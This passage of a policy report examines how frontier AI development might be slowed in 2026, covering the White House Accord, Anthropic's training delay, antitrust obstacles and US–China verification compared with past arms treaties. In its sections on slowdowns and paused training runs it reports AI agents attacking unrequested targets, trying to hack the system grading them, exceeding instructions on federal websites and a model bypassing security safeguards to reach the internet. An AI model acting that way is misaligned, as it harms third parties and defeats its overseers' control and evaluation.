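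A government could buy the assets instead. In January 2026 a Utah state agency bought assets of US Magnesium for $30 million over the objections of the company's lender, Wells Fargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Magnesium Approved for Bankruptcy Asset Sale to Utah Agency* (2026). The judge who approved that sale, Brendan Shannon, is also handling Character.AI's case. In 2009 the federal government put about $50 billion into General Motors and took a majority stake in the company that emerged from its bankruptcy. A public buyer is legally possible, though neither of these cases involved assets that can be copied in minutes, as an AI model can.

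A government that bought a failed lab could secure its weights and stop it from training stronger models. But officials who had spent billions on a lab might prefer to keep it running, particularly if they feared China. Lenders who expected a rescue would also have less reason to refuse loans for the next data centre, so promising to buy failed labs could speed up construction. Buying only the weights would be cheaper, but it wouldn't remove copies that partners already had.

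Customers can protect themselves through escrow, in which a neutral party holds a copy of the weights and releases it if the developer becomes insolvent. The law firm Baker Donelson says this is becoming more popular. Escrow makes sense for a model that reads invoices but could be a mistake for a dangerous one, because thieves could target the escrowed copy and a release would give the weights to another holder. It would be safer for the escrow agent to run the model for customers without handing over the weights, although someone would have to pay for the chips.

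A planned wind-down would deal with safety more directly. American nuclear operators must set aside money to dismantle their plants, partly because a bankrupt operator might have none left. A frontier lab could similarly pay into a trust that its creditors can't touch. If essential security staff and servers cost $20 million a month and an orderly closure took six months, the trust would need $120 million. The plan would specify who could receive the weights and which weights the company should delete. Deleting old models could hinder accident investigations, since researchers may need them. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but that promise doesn't settle who would look after them if it failed.

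Lenders would resist a plan that let a company delete assets the lenders could sell, and managers who still hoped for new investment might start the plan too late. A regulator could require the trust before a lab trained a model above a certain level of capability, while the lab still had money and the weights did not yet exist.

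## Attempts by AI companies to slow down

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab complied. Elon Musk signed the letter, then announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little about these behaviors by studying them.

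By 2026, people inside the labs were also asking for a slowdown. A company loses nothing by asking, but it can lose customers and fall behind its competitors if it starts a training run late.

### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. OpenAI's own statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

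In September Amodei argued that it was time to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

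Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting access to its models and training, much like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The Indian Express reported that they would have desks, badges and company laptops. A rival is more likely to believe in a slowdown that outsiders can check, though evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves.

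Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Musk also responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) lists Hassabis, who in January had been open to a joint pause, among the supporters. All three expressed support without committing to a particular speed.

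AI companies' lobbying is a reason to discount their calls to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* cites Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits in states including Massachusetts. In September, however, OpenAI dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

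### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its 308 words describe four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and for unintended hacking.
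- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and it names no auditors, as National Law Review points out in *Trump's AI Accord*.

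The Accord originally had no deadlines either. The White House announced some on 3 December, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies must have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

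None of this limits how fast a company develops stronger models, how much computing power it uses or how many data centres it builds. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass every audit while developing models as fast as it can. In Gan's model, audits without a speed limit reduce the danger but also lead labs to race faster.

AI Central argues that the Accord asks for less than any of the signatories had publicly demanded. Anthropic, for example, had called for a slowdown and embedded evaluators. The gap is some evidence against taking the September calls at face value. But six companies with different interests and a president who opposed "putting on brakes" were unlikely to agree on much more.

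The Accord's loose wording has advantages too. According to National Law Review, detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, and independent auditing at least means that managers are not the only judges of their own controls. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies could also make real improvements under the Accord before Congress passes a law, and the first deadlines will be a modest test of whether they do.

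### Training runs that companies stopped or postponed

OpenAI halted development of some models in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, and paused training again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the second pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, instead attributes the pause to an internal model that had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

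These halts to training were temporary, and no rival had promised to join them. OpenAI later said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost". A lab will therefore sometimes stop alone, at least when its own models have just misbehaved, though it may be acting out of self-interest, to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits. An incident does not always lead to a halt. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists hacks by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, but mentions no halt in response.

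Anthropic's delay is a better test of voluntary restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and to improve alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend.

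Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It is withholding new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. This protects the public from misuse and costs Anthropic sales, but the company can still use those models in its own research.

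A third measure does restrict that research. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work immediately. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

### How much time the measures buy

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial", in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasters at AI Futures Project expect the delay to matter much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimates:

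| Measure | Milestone | Postponed by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 months |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

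Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Even so, dangerous capabilities would be delayed by only a small fraction of the six weeks, because Anthropic can keep improving its methods in smaller experiments and apply them when the large run begins. Amodei acknowledges that this will recover some, but not all, of the lost time. Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January.

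The waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new frontier model. But a lab that waits can still use its previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 10% faster. In a 60-day wait, researchers do the work that would have taken about 55 days with the new model, so they lose about five days. If the new model would double the speed of research, they lose 30 days. A waiting period therefore delays research only slightly while models improve in small steps, and more when they improve abruptly.

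Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's takeoff model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The longer delay is about a third of a year, while Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

All these estimates come from one family of models, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The figures for the 60- to 90-day wait are also based on a wait that begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a lab that released many small updates might lose less time.

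If the forecast of 2 to 3 days is right, the training delay also puts Anthropic at very little disadvantage. In Gan's model, if three labs are evenly matched, arriving six weeks late lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31%, and arriving three days late hardly changes it. But if Anthropic believed when it decided that losing six weeks was a substantial sacrifice, its decision is still evidence that a leading lab will accept some disadvantage without a promise from its rivals.

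Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides when its own safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. The post still argues that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

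### How rivals responded

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published one of their own. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

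The new commitment was to publish OpenAI's progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This information is commercially sensitive, so publishing it does more than express support. It would also tell rivals something about progress they otherwise could not see, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

However, perplexity is a poor basis for a common limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that it is hard to compare across labs and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

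OpenAI wants labs to agree on these standards, while Amodei wants a law. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would have to assess the risks before each frontier training run and accept embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training runs and releases. Lifland supports that power but warns that, given the current state of risk assessment, officials would have to make contested judgements. AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power labs use for AI research.

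By early December, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX had not publicly matched Anthropic's six-week delay, though they may need more time to follow it. Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices help a company recruit, so its competitors copy them. New employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could lead rivals to adopt evaluators or better security, but it is less likely to make them delay, because they can gain from Anthropic's delay by carrying on.

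### Why competition law gets in the way

A lab can lawfully delay its own model, but labs that agree to delay together may violate the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the motive. Customers who lost money could sue for three times their losses. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

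Antitrust law can apply to agreements about research as well as prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. Safety may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

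Courts are more lenient towards common safety standards, because they usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Agreeing on how to test a model is therefore much less legally risky for labs than agreeing on when to train it, although agreements on when to train would do the most to slow the race.

Firms that only react to each other's speed, like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, could in principle avoid antitrust liability, because parallel behaviour is not illegal without an agreement. But if executives discussed their plans beforehand, those discussions could be evidence of an agreement. If a company publicly offered to slow down on the condition that a rival did too, regulators might treat the offer as an invitation to collude.

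Companies can lawfully lobby together for a limit that binds them all. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, or they can join an agreement that the government sponsors under the Defense Production Act, which provides a defence against antitrust claims. The government could therefore remove competition law as an obstacle, but all these routes depend on its cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to win rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

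### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Ferguson's suspicion is widely shared. Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition. AI Central warns that the Accord's signatories may have written the rules for everyone else, because the Accord's text suggests that Congress might later turn the four layers into law. Large labs already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If the full set of controls cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion of revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, but one with $100 million would spend half.

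A law could exempt small developers, or apply only to models above some level of capability. The cost objection is also weaker against a speed limit than against audits. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would mostly restrict the leaders. A company catching up could keep using its best model.

A limit that slowed every company equally would keep the leader in front, which is why the leader might agree to it and its competitors might not. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics are right that such a rule could preserve the current order, but it would be harder to persuade the leaders to accept a rule that took away their position.

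Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere, but argues that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Karpf expects embedded evaluators to become dependent on the companies they watch. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one, and an evaluator paid equally well by the industry would hardly be independent. Bank supervisors avoid some of this dependence because the government requires banks to admit them. Amodei's November proposal would also give AI evaluators legal backing, but that alone does not settle who would pay them.

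The timing of Anthropic's announcements also looks convenient. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that the company called for labs to slow down or pause in June 2026, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it announced the training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, following a record sale that raised $81 billion. Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

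A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. The employees who signed the July statement work for competing companies. Some people who know Anthropic well complain that it is going too fast, not that it exaggerates the danger. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios.

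*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic tries to stay at the front so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also pushes its rivals to develop stronger models. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can still influence its rivals, though less powerfully, when it is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up more than six weeks of its lead and still have others follow its example.

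## Limits between the United States and China

Anthropic can delay its own training but cannot make a Chinese lab do the same. So in the essay he published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The US and Chinese governments both responded within two days.

### How the two governments responded

Trump told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He accepted that "we can put guardrails" on AI but blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would help to address the risks. The next day he called the fears "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world,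 according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake America.

Johnson gives the familiar reason, but Trump's goes further. A president who thinks the shared danger is small would want to race even if China offered to stop, because he would see too little danger to justify joint restraint. American policy in September was weak evidence that competition prevents a slowdown, since the president did not want one.

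China's foreign ministry objected mainly to the call in Amodei's essay to keep advanced chips away from China. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither response ruled out a slowdown. Amodei had asked for both China's cooperation and measures to hold China back, so Beijing could reject his terms without taking a position on a slowdown.

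Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Xi's statement commits China to very little, and it helps Beijing present itself as the responsible power. In July China had launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries, which it presents to the developing world as a way to share the technology.

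### The incident channel and the November promises

In the week of Xi's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but Bill Bishop notes in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* that they had held one in Geneva in May 2024.

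After the summit, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and further talks on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage defines an incident, sets a date for the channel to open or specifies what a government must report.

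A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit AI development. To enforce a limit, each government would need regular information about the other's research, and Trump refused to provide it. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" because America led by at least a year.

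In November, after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Still, it marks a small shift from September, when Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

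### Chips and copied models

The United States lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, if the seller has a licence. Bessent says they have ordered few while China builds its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump would accept selling China no chips at all, but expects China would then make its own.

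Until November, Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could often rent them abroad. The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November that restricts this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100 chips. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed in foreign data centres, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

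The department may not have this power. It used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Smuggling also weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smuggling is taking place, PBS News reported.

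These controls slow only one side, so they cannot replace an agreement, but they could help bring one about. Xi wants Washington to loosen them, which gives the United States something to trade. The new rule also makes data centres keep records of who uses their chips, and Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors would need the same information to verify an agreement. But American export records will become less informative as China makes more of its own chips.

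The other dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said many AI companies use the technique, and accused America of pursuing a monopoly. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Whoever is right, distillation complicates any limit on training, because a fairly small training run can produce a strong model if someone else has already completed a larger one.

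### Whether China wants the same thing

*Against racing to AGI* counts a country as racing only if the aim of reaching AGI first drives most of what it does about frontier AI. By that definition, a country could buy enormous numbers of chips without racing, if it mainly wanted its factories, hospitals and offices to use AI.

China's official policy fits that second description better. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, sets adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Chinese academic Di, in *China’s AI Strategy*, contrasts this approach with an American quest for the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst who introduces the essay, agrees that the Chinese leadership so far seems to favour practical uses.

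However, some Chinese companies have the same goal as American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company is aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a plan for superintelligence in September 2025. Wide use is also a form of competition in Di's account. Di urges China to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt its AI. There is decent evidence that Beijing has not made superintelligence a national goal, but it could adopt that goal in secret.

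The distinction affects what China might agree to. A country that mainly wants wide use of AI gives up relatively little if it stops training stronger models, but a great deal if it stops building the data centres that run AI models. Unfortunately, construction is much easier to check than training.

### What a binding limit would have to do

An agreement would have to define what it forbids, detect breaches in time and ensure that a country loses more than it gains by cheating. Even defining what to forbid is difficult. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that America and China cap the gigawatts of data centres they add. Satellites could check much of the added capacity, but the cap would not limit training on existing chips.

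*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would instead set limits based on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would apply even to a repeat of that training.

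Inspectors have less time to act when a cluster is larger. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in seven hours, 100 chips in nine and a half months, and 16 chips in about five years. Quarterly visits might be enough for the cluster of 100, but the largest data centres would need continuous monitoring. The draft would exempt only clusters of up to 16 such chips.

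The penalty has to be larger when detection is less likely. Suppose a secret project takes six months, inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it each month, and success is worth 100. Inspectors would catch it 74% of the time, so a penalty of about 36 would deter it. If better algorithms cut the project to two months, inspectors would catch it only 36% of the time, and the penalty would have to be about 178.

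No court can impose such a loss on a superpower. The other country could resume its own training, cut off trade or threaten sabotage. But none of these would deter a country that expected lasting dominance, so inspectors would have to find the project before it was finished.

### Ways of checking

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, covers methods that a country can use by itself as well as methods that need its rival's consent. Satellites and trade records belong to the first group, while inspections and evaluators belong to the second.

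| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a country has | What the chips are doing, and any chips missing from the records |
| Power use | Where the large data centres are | Small sites, and whether a large site is training a model or serving customers |
| Inspections | Whether a site matches its owner's declaration | Changes between visits, and sites nobody has declared |
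| Monitoring of chip use | Whether a cluster is running a large training job | Advances that need little computing power |
| Resident evaluators | What researchers are working on and what new models can do | Work at other sites, or anything the company does not share |

Monitoring power use, for example, can reveal only large clusters of chips. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s need roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The 750 chips in the American export rule need about one megawatt, too little to stand out.

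Better algorithms weaken every method that relies on large amounts of hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run at the draft treaty's limit could, after three years, match a run that takes 27 times as many operations today, more than GPT-4 needed. Negotiators could lower the limit at the same rate, but 16 chips that need five years to reach the current limit would reach the new one in 67 days. Inspectors would then have to watch a rapidly growing number of small clusters.

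Resident evaluators can see a better algorithm before anyone uses it in a large training run, so they would become more important as chip counts became less informative. But they would also learn a company's most valuable secrets. An American lab that fears Chinese spies would be reluctant to admit a Chinese evaluator, and a Chinese lab would have the same worry about Americans. Monitoring equipment that reported only the size of a training run would reveal less, but both governments would have to trust it.

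In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to develop this technology now, although they are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. Developing it now is sensible because doing so commits nobody to a treaty. They also want to extend America's lead over China to gain leverage in negotiations, but Beijing would probably see that as more containment.

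### Two proposed agreements

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasters whose estimates of Anthropic's delay appear above, published *AI 2040*, which contains a proposal called Plan A. The United States and China would agree to slow AI down so that nobody builds superintelligence before 2040. Developers would make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. The agreement would also include deterrence by sabotage. Countries would deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing power if it tried to break away.

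Plan A is a form of pacing, since AI would keep improving. The economy might still double in size every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. Kokotajlo calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of.

Semafor doubts that world leaders would cooperate as the plan requires. Even if they did, and there were only a 5% chance each year that one side withdrew, the agreement would have about an even chance of lasting the 14 years to 2040. The plan also depends on dangerous progress needing large data centres and scarce chips, as Buteau notes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*. Publishing every discovery could undermine that assumption, because better algorithms would let more countries do dangerous work with fewer chips. But publication would also let regulators see the improvement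 coming and tighten the limits.

MIRI's draft agreement would forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries could join later. An executive council would carry out inspections and could change the rules, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The draft would halt the training of stronger models but let people keep using today's AI.

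*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks of the treaty it proposes. The treaty would give up America's lead, could leak sensitive information and would hurt industry and financial markets. It would also delay AI's benefits with no fixed end date, since the halt would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely. The ban on research is the hardest part to defend. A government that enforced it would have to monitor what scientists work on, and an authoritarian government might welcome the excuse to do so. Without the ban, though, better algorithms would gradually make the treaty's limit on training useless.

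Neither proposal is close to adoption. Both would require much more of the two governments than a hotline does, so the record of earlier agreements between rivals is relevant.

### What happened to earlier agreements

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. They also scrapped many ships, including some still under construction. The treaty set fixed ratios, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. There were no inspectors, but governments exchanged information about new ships, and a battleship is hard to hide. The countries later extended the halt, which lasted until the end of 1936. Meanwhile they competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan resented its lower ratio, gave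 notice in 1934 and left two years later.

This is a clear case of rivals halting the construction of the most important weapon of their time. It also suggests how a limit on data centres might fail. Companies could turn to whatever the agreement left open, such as better algorithms, and if China had accepted a permanent American lead, it might eventually leave the agreement, as Japan did.

**The Partial Test Ban Treaty.** The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain informally halted nuclear testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union ended the halt in September 1961 with a large series of tests it had prepared in advance, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could check compliance from outside each other's territory by sampling the air and using satellites and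 other sensors. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

The treaty is still in force, and the three countries have largely kept to it, though some underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The ban covered only the tests that negotiators could detect. It reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

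President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention then banned such weapons for every member but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

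The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention remains in force but has no routine inspections, because the United States rejected a plan for them in 2001.

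AI research looks similar in that civilian and military work use the same equipment, a small team can make an important discovery, and a breach can stay hidden for years. This precedent is the strongest support for the claim that rivals would cheat, but it comes from an agreement with almost no means of detecting violations.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspected cuts in their nuclear weapons. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors visited bases at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Further treaties limited long-range weapons. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has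 about 12,000 today.

The treaties did not last. The United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and left the 1987 treaty in 2019. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting long-range weapons, stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Even so, two enemies let each other's officials live next to their weapons plants for more than a decade, so rivals might accept resident evaluators.

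All of these agreements began while their members distrusted one another. They worked best where the banned thing was large and countable, and where a cheater could not gain a decisive lead before the others responded. New data centres are large and countable, large training runs less so, and research hardly at all. Whether a cheater could gain a decisive lead in AI depends on how quickly AI can speed up its own development.

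Time to prepare may be scarcer than the will to agree. Negotiators in Moscow settled the nuclear test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, but they had five years of earlier talks to draw on, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both governments. An AI disaster might make Washington and Beijing equally willing to sign an agreement quickly, but they could enforce only the limits that their inspectors already knew how to check.
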